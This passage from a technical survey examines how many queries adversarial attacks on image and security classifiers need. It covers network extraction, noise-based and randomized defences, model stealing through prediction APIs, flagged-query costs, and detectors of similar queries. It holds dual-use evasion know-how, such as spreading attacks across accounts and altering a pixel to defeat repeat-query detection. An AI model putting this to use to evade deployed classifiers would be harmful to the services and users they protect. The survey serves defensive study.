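| Fashion-MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

The times exclude collecting the bends, which accounts for nearly all the queries. Each bend takes about 265,000 queries, because the attacker needs a separate binary search for each of the 784 coordinates on each side of the bend. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each network with six. The six-layer networks had only 4% more parameters but required 20 times as many queries.

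The CIFAR-10 network might require even more queries. If the queries per bend grow in proportion to the number of input coordinates, a million bends would take around 10^12 queries.

The agreement rates were measured on 100,000 inputs of random noise, so they show fidelity on noise, not on pictures. Noise can miss parts of a network that matter for pictures. Ito and colleagues did not count units that were active on at most 1% of the noise inputs, but such units could be active on many digits. Only the six-layer networks had any, with three out of 96 in the MNIST network and one in the Fashion-MNIST network. The lowest agreement was for a four-layer network in which the attack had recovered every unit, so missing units can't explain the disagreement there. Numerical error, the other cause Ito and colleagues suggest, is more likely.

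### The conditions for extraction

Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, can submit any list of real numbers, and is attacking a fully connected ReLU network that runs at high numerical precision. The first assumption fits the formal threat model, in which the attacker knows the learning algorithm. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the architecture.

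The formal model also allows an attacker to submit any numbers, but an image service will usually accept only picture files. In a format with 256 brightness levels, a binary search along one coordinate ends after eight queries, well before it reaches the precision needed to measure a bend. The binary searches also depend on the classifier always giving the same label to the same input.

Modern image classifiers are larger than these targets, and most contain convolutions, attention or other components that a fully connected ReLU network lacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked labelled only 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for its type, while the ResNet-18 networks in the earlier comparison of training runs reached about 95%.

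### Paying per input or once

An attack that takes 5,000 queries per input needs 5 million queries for 1,000 inputs and 5 billion for a million. Copying a network with 5.3 billion queries therefore takes fewer queries once the attacker has more than about 1.06 million inputs to alter. If the copy requires 106 billion queries, the break-even point is about 21 million inputs. MNIST contains only 70,000 images. The break-even figures combine attacks on different networks, so they give only the order of magnitude.

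Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, an attacker could make 5,000 queries in less than three minutes and 5 million in about 46 hours. Copying a four-layer network would take 5.6 years, and copying a six-layer one would take more than a century.

In the formal model, the attacker makes one set of queries and receives a rule that covers every input. The attacks on single inputs don't produce such a rule, because she uses the queries for one image to learn how to alter that image and has to start again with the next. An exact copy of the classifier gives her a rule, but she may be using queries to learn far more than she needs, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cells.

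She can also combine the approaches. Suppose a transfer attack would fool the target on 600 of 1,000 images. She uses one query per image to find out which ones it fools, then 5,000 on each of the remaining 400. The total is about 2 million queries instead of 5 million, and the surrogate may also help her with those 400. The formal adversary can't do this once she has delivered her rule.

### Why success with many queries says little about fewer

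A successful attack with 5,000 queries proves that 5,000 are enough for that attacker, classifier and success rate, which gives an upper bound on the number needed. An experiment cannot prove that 4,000 are too few, because it tests one method at a time. The proof would have to rule out every possible way of choosing 4,000 queries, including methods that nobody has invented.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median distance after 5,000 queries was 2.34. A defender who relied on this result in 2018 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a limit of 5,000 queries per image gave good protection against changes of length 0.3. A year later, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.21 with the same number of queries, though the classifier was no weaker.

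The extraction counts may leave even more room for improvement. If the attacker has no idea of the 13,546 parameters' values beforehand, recovering them to about five decimal places takes around 230,000 bits of information. Each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.32 bits, so she needs at least about 69,000 queries. The actual attack used nearly 80,000 times as many. The true minimum could be anywhere between these two counts, or below the lower one if she can predict some of the parameters from her knowledge of the task and the learning algorithm.

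Even a proof that extracting the classifier's parameters takes billions of queries would not give a lower bound on query complexity, because an attacker who only wants a working perturbation function does not need the parameters.

The counts are also upper bounds only for the particular networks attacked. Query complexity depends on success across training runs, whereas these experiments typically attack many images on one trained network per architecture. Even a precise success rate from a thousand images doesn't show how the attack would perform on the next training run. Confirming the 99% requirement for the four-layer extraction would take 299 successes in a row, or about 1.6 trillion queries.

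## Adding randomness to the classifier

Most query-based attacks assume that the classifier always gives the same label to the same input. A defender can exploit this assumption by adding randomness to the classifier, since a single misleading reply can make a binary search converge on the wrong point.

### Three kinds of randomness

The defender can add randomness at three stages. In ordinary training, the randomness B is the hidden seed. At deployment, she can draw a secret transformation once, such as a random pattern that she adds to every input before classifying it. She can also draw fresh noise for each query.

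| Kind | When the defender draws it | Reply to a repeated query | Covered by the formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden seed | Once, in training | Always the same | Yes, as B |
| Secret transformation | Once, at deployment | Always the same | Yes, as part of B |
| Fresh noise | For every query | Can change | No |

The definitions of Głuch and Urbanke cover a secret transformation because the attacker still faces one fixed classifier f. The transformation's random bits are added to B, and the learning algorithm becomes "train, then transform". If noise is drawn afresh for each query, there is no fixed f, so their error set and white-box optimum are undefined. One could instead measure error by each input's probability of receiving a wrong label. The general lower bound would still hold, since q noisy replies lead to at most 2^q leaves, but it would not account for any difficulty the noise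 causes the attacker.

Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness both when training classifiers and when using them. On intrusion-detection and spam data, this made random forests harder to evade, even though they already contain some randomness. This result alone doesn't show which stage produced the gain.

### A defence for any classifier

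Głuch and Urbanke's universal defence takes any accurate classifier f and builds a new classifier g from it. They introduced it in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. It works as follows:

1. Cut the space at random into cells, each smaller across than the distance between the two classes.
2. Find the cell that contains the input, and consider all the data that fall in that cell.
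3. Return the label that f gives to most of those data.

The error rate of g is at most twice that of f. Each cell is too small to contain data from both classes, so g can mislabel a cell only if f mislabels at least half of its data. Suppose a cell holds 2% of all inputs. If the inputs f mislabels there make up 0.9% of all inputs, g corrects them. If they make up 1.1%, g mislabels the whole 2%, which is less than twice 1.1%.

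The defence adapts randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that f gives most often. Ordinary smoothing can make an accurate classifier inaccurate. For example, suppose the data fill two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart, and f labels the left disc −1 and everything else +1, so it makes no mistakes on the data. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a noisy copy of the left disc's centre lands outside the disc 61% of the time, and noisy copies of the disc's other points land outside even more often. The smoothed classifier therefore labels everything +1 and is wrong on half the data. In d dimensions, smoothing can multiply the error rate by a factor that grows exponentially with d. The cells prevent this because they keep the two classes apart.

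If g labels an input correctly, an attacker has to move it across a wall into another cell to change its label. The simplest partition is a grid of cubes with a random offset. If the classes are a distance 1 apart, the cubes need sides of about 1/√d to keep their diagonals below 1. A move of length ε′ along one coordinate then crosses a wall with probability √d · ε′. A diagonal move of the same length changes all d coordinates, which raises the probability to as much as d · ε′. Głuch and Urbanke therefore use a less regular partition from earlier work. It carves balls out of the space one after another and keeps the probability at order √d · ε′ in every direction.

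### How far the guarantee reaches

Theorem 3 in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* turns this into a lower bound. If the classes are a distance ε apart and the attacker may move inputs by ε′, the query complexity of the defended classifier is at least of order

ε / (√d · ε′).

The reasoning is that k attempts are at most k times as likely to cross a wall as one attempt. The original version of the defence redrew the partition after every query, so it was a form of fresh noise. Each attempt then has the same small chance of success, whatever the attacker has learned. If the defender redraws the partition only every k queries, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of k.

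For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. With a separation of 1, and ignoring constants, the guarantee against 100 queries covers only distances up to about 0.00018. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is 1/255 in a single value, which moves the image by about 0.0039. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any change that such a file can store.

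The theorem also can't hold exactly as published. Głuch and Urbanke call it a "simple rephrasing" of their 2019 result, but that result limits the absolute probability that an attack succeeds, whereas query complexity compares the attack with the white-box optimum. Suppose the defended classifier always mislabels 1% of inputs. If ε′ is small enough, even an attacker with full knowledge can barely raise the error rate above 1%, so an attacker who changes nothing reaches half the optimum. The query complexity is then 0, while the published lower bound grows without limit as ε′ shrinks.

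Even in absolute terms, keeping the partition secret adds little. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* also contains a guarantee against attackers who know every wall, which covers distances of order ε/d because few inputs lie that close to a wall. With the same numbers, that distance is about 0.00033, which is more than the 0.00018 that the secret partition guarantees against 100 queries. Ignoring constants, secrecy extends the guarantee only against attackers with fewer than about √d queries, which is 55 here.

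A majority vote over all possible partitions would do better without any secret. If ε′ is small enough that no move changes more than a quarter of the votes, the vote still labels an input correctly after a move whenever more than three quarters of the partitions labeled it correctly before. Each partition mislabels at most a fraction 2R(f) of the inputs, so at most a fraction 8R(f) are labeled correctly by three quarters of the partitions or fewer. An attacker with full knowledge who can move inputs a distance of order ε/√d, about 0.018 here, could therefore make the vote mislabel at most eight times as many inputs as f does. This argument is not in either paper, and it ignores the computation the vote requires.

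Even one partition would require an enormous amount of data. More than 10^5,000 cubes with sides of 1/√d fit into the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, so nearly all of them contain no known example. The defender could instead average f over random points in each cube, but Głuch and Urbanke note that this has no guarantee, because an accurate classifier can behave erratically away from the data. The defense is more promising if the data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, because the guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge then depends on the surface's dimension.

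### Noise added to every input

Adding noise to each incoming image takes much less computation. Qin and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2021, and Byun, Go and Kim's 2022 work also suggested that it hinders query-based attacks. One such attack, HopSkipJump, estimates a direction from the labels of points a tiny distance from the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per colour value moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8 in total, and typically by about 0.05 towards or away from a flat boundary, which is enough to mask the effect of the attacker's tiny steps.

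*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) reports how much adding noise lowers accuracy. It measures protection by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Against PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed for noisy replies, noise of 0.07 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 30%. The defender has to keep the noise below 0.02 to preserve accuracy on unaltered images, but robust accuracy above 70% requires noise of 0.05.

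Zimmer and colleagues reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy by adding noise only when the classifier's highest score is below a threshold. Most ordinary images receive a high score for one class, so they get no noise. An attacker who searches for the decision boundary can't avoid low scores, because two classes tie at the boundary and neither can score above 1/2. With this method, robust accuracy against PopSkipJump rose by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2%. Against SurFree, an attack that exploits the boundary's geometry, robust accuracy rose by up to 34% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

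The same rule gives no protection when a transfer attack produces an image that the classifier mislabels with a high score. The defence adds no noise to that image, as with an ordinary image.

### Altered scores

A service that returns scores can distort them without changing any labels. An attacker who uses scores tries to shrink the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, until the label changes. An earlier defence, AAA, does this by reporting margins that rise and fall in waves as the true margin shrinks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated AAA with a simple attack that alternates between trying to lower the reported margin and trying to raise it, switching whenever it gets stuck. This lowered the defended classifier's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

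In Fu and colleagues' own defence, the reported margin jumps between a rising line and a falling one. With their example settings, true margins of 4.4, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 are reported as 5.48, 1.32, 4.36 and 1.80. An attacker who has reached 3.6 and finds a better image at 2.8 sees the reported margin rise from 1.32 to 4.36, so she may well reject it. They report that this defence outperformed AAA and random input noise on ImageNet, even against attackers who adapted to it.

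The jumps follow a fixed rule, so this defence confuses the attacker without any randomness. Fu and colleagues say it "neither helps nor harms" against attackers who use only labels, so it leaves query complexity in the formal model unchanged. An attacker who finds the scores useless can ignore them and switch to a label-only attack, so the defence can at most raise the number of queries she needs to the number required by that attack.

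### A random committee for each query

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) defend against label-only attackers by answering each query with a random selection of weak classifiers. To build these, they start from a trained classifier and score each input feature for importance and robustness. They measure importance by how much accuracy falls when they shuffle the feature's values, and robustness by how little accuracy changes when they add small random noise to the feature. They use the sum of the two scores to choose several subsets of features, then train a weak classifier on each subset with noisy copies of the training data.

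They report much better resistance to evasion with little loss of accuracy, but only on synthetic data. The threat model assumes that the attacker uses multi-line search, which was designed for classifiers that always give the same reply to the same query. The model doesn't include an attacker who repeats her queries.

Repeating a query could be very effective against a randomized classifier. Suppose four of ten weak classifiers would accept a malicious message. A majority vote of all ten would always block it. If three chosen at random vote on each query instead, at least two of them accept the message in 40 of the 120 possible committees, so the attacker needs three attempts on average to get it through.

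### What repetition recovers

Repetition also helps an attacker who is still learning the boundary. Suppose a noisy classifier returns its usual label for an input with probability 0.6, independently each time. She repeats the query n times and takes the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most

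exp(−2n · 0.1²) = exp(−0.02n).

This falls below 1% at n = 231. The bound is cautious, and about 130 repeats are actually enough.

A whole binary search needs more repeats per step because every step has to be right. For 20 steps with a total failure probability of 1%, the same inequality requires 381 repeats per step, or 7,620 queries instead of 20. A cleverer attacker may need fewer, but she still needs at least about 680, because each noisy label carries at most 0.029 bits of information. Noise at this level therefore multiplies the number of queries she needs by a bounded factor, but the total can still be large. Repeating each query of a 5,000-query attack 231 times takes about 1.2 million queries per image.

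The factor grows as the probability approaches 1/2. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 and a flat boundary, an input 0.013 from the boundary gets its usual label 60% of the time. The attacker needs about four times as many repeats at half that distance, and no number of repeats is enough on the boundary itself. But she doesn't need to find the boundary exactly, because the classifier gives the wrong label 84% of the time if she goes 0.05 beyond it.

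*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) tested a simple version of this idea. The simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent replies, which made her attacks 16.7% more effective.

By averaging the noisy classifier's answers, an attacker can learn its average behaviour, but this helps only if that behaviour is vulnerable. In the version of the universal defence that redraws its partition, no move within the guaranteed distance has more than a small chance of success, so even an attacker who knows the exact probabilities can't find a reliable move within that distance.

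A defender can also make repeating a query useless by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. This replaces fresh noise with a secret, fixed transformation. The attacker can respond by changing one pixel by one brightness level each time, which gives her new noise for almost the same image. To stop that, the defender would have to recognise near-identical queries.

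### Persistent attackers

Randomness can help an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a noisy classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p on each attempt, it labels the image correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts.

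Using CIFAR-10 images, Lucas and colleagues compared standard randomised smoothing with a version that used the same noise patterns for every prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the standard version's robust accuracy fell below that of the fixed-noise version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

Fixing the noise removes the benefit of resubmitting an identical image, but some images will then get a wrong label every time. An attacker who can choose among many images, or among many slightly different versions of one, can search for the misclassified ones.

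### Whether randomness hides weaknesses

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes a defence harder to test. An attack may fail because errors are rare near the inputs, or merely because noise distorts its measurements. Testers often use label-only attacks to tell these cases apart, as Brendel and colleagues did with defensive distillation, but noise disrupts those attacks too. Testers then have to design a special attack for each kind of randomness.

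Lucas and colleagues use a simpler check for fixed classifiers. They query a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image. If the grid finds errors that a gradient attack misses in the same slice, the defence may only be hiding them. On an undefended classifier, a single run of the gradient attack found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On a classifier with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that earlier researchers had broken, the gradient attack found 63% and the grid found 95%.

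They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it. To see what a defender would lose by removing randomness, they fixed the noise in three randomised defences and attacked both versions with white-box methods. Randomised smoothing with at least five noisy copies was about equally robust with fixed or fresh noise, and so was a defence based on an energy model. DiffPure, the third, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise.

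Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its fixed denoising step. The 21-point gap is still large. Changing the noise may protect the classifier, or it may only disrupt the attack used in the test. The recovery with only three patterns fits the second explanation well, since an attacker who knew the patterns could average over them, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

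The case against randomness is weaker for query-bounded attackers. Lucas and colleagues' recommendation is for white-box defences, and they accept that randomness helps against query-based attacks. Zimmer and colleagues also distinguish the two settings. PopSkipJump shows that testers can design label-only attacks for noisy classifiers. Randomised smoothing comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no small change to the input alters the label. The certificate relies on random noise, so fixing the noise invalidates it if the attacker knows the fixed patterns.

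In the formal model, the attacker would not know the training sample or the random seed. Lucas and colleagues suggest studying how much an attacker gains from knowing a fixed seed, which would directly measure how much a secret transformation helps the defender.

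## Observations of deployed classifiers

In the laboratory, queries are free and nobody tries to stop the attacker. Companies that deploy classifiers may charge for queries, limit their number, suspend accounts and look for suspicious patterns. Researchers began testing attacks on commercial services in 2016.

### Copying classifiers through prediction services

In 2016, customers could upload data to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or BigML, which trained a classifier on the data and answered queries to it over the web. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted classifiers that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML.

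All four services returned precise scores as well as labels. Amazon used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum w·x + β of the d input features and converts it into a score p between 0 and 1. With two classes, an attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

A score of 73.1%, for example, means that the weighted sum is 1.00. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find the d weights and β. The digit classifier in the table has ten classes and 64 features, so the attack took 10 × 65 = 650 queries. For the other two Amazon classifiers, the service sorted numeric values into bins before classifying them, so the attackers first had to find the bin edges by binary search.

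| Service | Classifier | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression on synthetic points in the plane | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression on handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression predicting income | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree on credit data | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the classifier's owner |

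Each copy agreed with its target on every input tested. A decision tree checks the input against a series of conditions and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a score. Most leaves on BigML's tree had different scores, so the attackers could tell which leaf an input had reached. They changed one feature at a time and noted when the leaf changed, which revealed the conditions.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried extraction without scores, on classifiers they ran themselves. Lowd and Meek's method, which searches for the boundary along one feature at a time, took about 2,050 queries on average for two-class logistic regression, 50 times as many as with scores. Training a copy on well-chosen queries took an average of 827 queries to reach 99% agreement with the original. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 2,050 queries would have cost 21 cents, so hiding the scores would have done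 little to protect these simple classifiers.

### Substitute models on commercial platforms

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute network on synthetic inputs labelled by the target, instead of solving for the target's parameters. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of the inputs they had perturbed to fool the substitute. The rates were 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google.

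Głuch and Urbanke modelled the q-bounded adversary on this test, which is the closest match among the tests on commercial services described here. Each success rate is also a lower bound on the share of the white-box optimum that the attack reached at that perturbation size. But each service hosted only one target, so the test did not measure success across 99% of training runs.

The attack didn't depend on knowing the learning algorithm either. In their study of transferability, Papernot and colleagues say they didn't know which techniques Amazon and Google used, and learned that Amazon's was logistic regression only while analysing the results.

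The attackers had created these targets in their own account, so the training sample was not hidden from them, although the attack did not use it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision, which they point out is a different kind of service. Google had trained it on large amounts of its own data, and the researchers knew neither the data nor the training method.

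More recent tests don't always need queries, and the 2025 attack on Google's Magika used its public weights instead.

### How secret the training sample and seed are

If a company trains on a public dataset, the attacker can obtain the whole training sample S. If the learning algorithm uses no randomness, as with nearest neighbour, nothing else is hidden. Logistic regression is nearly as exposed, because its usual training problem has a single best solution that every run approaches, whatever the seed. If the classifier is a neural network, the attacker still does not know the randomness B used in training.

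B may be a small secret. If it is a 32-bit seed, S leads to at most 2^32 different networks. A rule made for the most likely network succeeds with probability at least 2^−32, so the general lower bound can never exceed 32 queries. An attacker with unlimited computing power could train all 2^32 networks and discard those that disagree with the target's replies. If any two networks disagreed on 16% of the attacker's queries, like the ResNet-18 networks compared earlier, about 150 queries would almost certainly leave only the right one.

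Training four billion networks at one minute each would take about 8,000 years of computing time. The attacker's task is much easier if the defender chose a common seed such as 0 or 42, though hardware differences can still keep the attacker from reproducing the target exactly.

Many companies build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means training a network with public weights further on their own data. How much of the classifier stays secret depends on how much of the network changes. Suppose a company freezes the public network, which turns each photograph into 768 numbers, and trains only a two-class logistic regression on top. The attacker can compute the 768 numbers herself, so only 769 parameters are secret. If the service returns precise scores, she can recover these parameters by solving the equations above for 769 suitable photographs, however large the company's private sample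 is.

This method fails if fine-tuning changes all the weights, but the attacker can still fine-tune her own copy from the same public weights. In the copied-network experiment in the first section, altering one weight made the copies diverge only if it was done early in training. Models fine-tuned from the same fully trained weights may therefore stay fairly close to each other, although using different fine-tuning data is a much larger change than altering one weight.

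Some services reveal information about S. BigML gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data. Amazon chose its bins so that each held an equal share of the training values, and Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges and so learned something about how those values were distributed. They also extracted recognisable training images from a type of classifier that stores some of its training examples, but none of the services offered that type.

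Periodic retraining draws S and B again, which makes replies about the old classifier less useful. Retraining works best against slow attacks. At the rate limit used earlier, copying a small four-layer network would take 5.6 years, and monthly retraining would interrupt it dozens of times. Extracting Amazon's income classifier took two and a half minutes, so an attack that fast could finish between retrainings. If the company only adds a few new examples to the old sample, the old and new boundaries may also have much in common, and replies about the shared parts would remain useful.

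*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the stronger claim that attacks are especially impractical against classifiers that change over time. It also criticises earlier studies for ignoring these changes.

### Price and limits on use

Query fees deter only the largest attacks. In 2016, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and Amazon charged $0.10. An attack that uses 5,000 queries on one image would cost $2.50 at Google's minimum price or $0.50 at Amazon's price. Copying a four-layer network with 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2.7 million or $530,000, and copying a six-layer network with 106 billion queries would cost $53 million or $10.6 million.

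Social media platforms don't charge for uploads, but they penalise users whose posts break the rules. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore distinguish flagged queries, which the classifier assigns to the class the attacker wants to avoid, from all others. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

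where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of being flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Meta's and Twitter's rules that a flagged query harms an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. At the time, Facebook users could put 1,000 photographs in an album, and Twitter users could post 2,400 times a day. But Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

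Label-only attacks do badly by this measure because they repeatedly query points close to the boundary, on both sides of it. In tests on an ImageNet network, at least half of their queries were flagged. An attack flagged half the time would reach Meta's seventh violation after about 14 queries, long before approaching any daily limit.

### Trading flagged queries for ordinary ones

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making a larger number of unflagged ones. Suppose she wants to find the boundary among 1,000 positions on a line. Binary search takes ten queries, about half of them flagged. If she instead starts on the permitted side and moves one position at a time, she may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.

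Debenedetti and colleagues used 200 pictures to test RayS, an existing label-only attack, and a more cautious version of it on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a median change of 32 out of 255 brightness levels, RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The cautious version needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79.

RayS uses fewer queries when all are counted equally. If each flag adds the equivalent of r ordinary queries, the totals are 225 + 172r for RayS and 311 + 79r for the cautious version, so the cautious version has the lower total when r exceeds 0.92. Under rules like Meta's, with seven violations per account, its 79 flagged queries would use up 12 accounts, compared with 25 for RayS. These account numbers are hypothetical, because the tested service, where sexual images were expected, penalised nobody for sending them.

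The commercial detector was harder to evade than the laboratory classifiers. On the laboratory classifiers, the cautious attack reached a change of 8 brightness levels with 103 to 181 flagged queries. A change of 32 levels is noticeable. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the detector was harder to evade because it accepted only whole brightness levels, while laboratory attacks often measure much smaller steps.

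Trading more total queries for fewer flagged ones is much less favourable for attacks that limit straight-line distance. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries on ImageNet, 953 of them flagged. The cautious version cut the flagged queries to about 610 but raised the total to about 1.1 million, so it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is within the estimated range but not at its lower end. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, have since designed attacks that minimise the total cost for a given difference in price between flagged and ordinary queries, instead of only avoiding flagged ones.

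A limit on flagged queries also tightens the general lower bound. The proof counts the possible sequences of replies, normally 2^q. If at most k replies may be "flagged", the number falls to

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k),

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the q queries. With 1,000 queries and at most seven flagged, that is about 2 × 10^17, or 2^57.4. In this bound, such an attacker can therefore gain no more than she would from 58 queries without a limit on flags. Each additional account relaxes the limit.

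### Detecting similar queries

A company can look for patterns of similar queries instead of counting violations. Attacks on a single input usually send many slightly different versions of it, so a detector can store past queries and compare each new one with them. It has to compare queries from different accounts, because an attacker could otherwise avoid detection by dividing the attack among several.

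Two studies from 2024 measured how well this works in simulation. The researchers ran the attacks and the detectors themselves and used standard datasets in place of customers' queries.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examined how detectable evasion attempts are. They ran a score-based attack on a CIFAR-10 network. Without a detector, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after 63 queries on average. With Blacklight, an existing detector, storing the last 50 queries, it succeeded in only 24 of 100 trials. In the other 76, Blacklight detected the attack after 17 queries on average.

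*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that links each new query to the most similar earlier one and looks for the patterns these links form during an attack. In tests of six attacks on four image datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic, it recognised 96% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others. It needed 20.2 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight and another earlier detector, but those two missed more of the attack queries.

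The detector clears its records every 24 hours to save memory, so an attacker starts each day with no queries on record. Li and colleagues put the average attack at 6,721 queries. If the attacker can make only 20.2 queries a day before the detector catches her, she needs about 333 days (6,721 / 20.2) to produce one altered image.

That estimate depends heavily on the choice of average. The mean of 6,721 queries is taken over 24 averages, one for each pairing of attack and dataset, ranging from 167 to 49,570. The median is about 2,400 queries, which would take 119 days. The fastest attack, on CIFAR-10, needed 167 queries and was detected after 45 on average, so four days would be enough. An attacker who can choose her method and target may therefore need days instead of a year.

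Attackers who adapt to a detector can weaken it considerably. In the simulation by Eykholt and colleagues, adapting raised the attacker's success rate to almost 100% but required more queries. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the stronger of two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 78% and 88% of the time against the two earlier detectors, but only 4% of the time against the new one. Both kinds came from earlier research, so an attack designed for the new detector might do better.

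Detectors can also flag innocent users. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands, the largest with 117,577 items, and it raised no false alarms. Li and colleagues ran it on frames from videos of faces, and it wrongly flagged 31.68% of them, while their own detector flagged 0.23%. Consecutive frames of a video are almost identical, so Blacklight might suit a service where people upload separate photographs but not one that analyses video.

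### What real attackers do

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both incidents and security researchers' tests. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four of its cases. In one, researchers noticed that the e-mail security company Proofpoint put its classifier's scores in the headers of scanned messages. They sent many e-mails, trained a substitute on the scores and used it to get past the filter. Kaspersky's researchers attacked their own company's malware detector in much the same way. In a third case, a badly configured server exposed private code and credentials belonging to the facial recognition company Clearview AI. An attacker could have used these to download information about the company's models without querying the models.

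The fourth case was the only crime. Starting in 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike moving faces, then fed them to a facial recognition system from a phone that bypassed its camera. They registered false identities for a shell company and issued fake tax invoices. Nothing seems to have limited the number of attempts, and Eykholt and colleagues describe the method as closer to brute force than a refined attack.

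In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for such attacks in practice by examining inputs to a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. Eykholt and colleagues report that the study found small traces of attempts to fool the classifier, but none used a published attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, much as spammers did twenty years earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, where content passes through a long series of other defences against automation and improper access before it reaches a spam classifier.

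This kind of evidence can miss successful attacks, because an input that fools the detector is recorded as legitimate. It also comes from only a few systems. Still, it suggests that many attackers succeed, or at least try to, with changes that require no queries and no knowledge of S or B.

Attackers are especially likely to use simple methods where they get no direct replies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that companies don't design network intrusion detectors for outsiders to query, and considers simple blind changes the most practical attack on them. An intruder may learn only indirectly that the detector has caught her, for instance when her malware stops reporting back. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an unsophisticated attacker who doesn't compute gradients could follow much the same procedure as their own attack on Magika,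 trying random changes and keeping the best.
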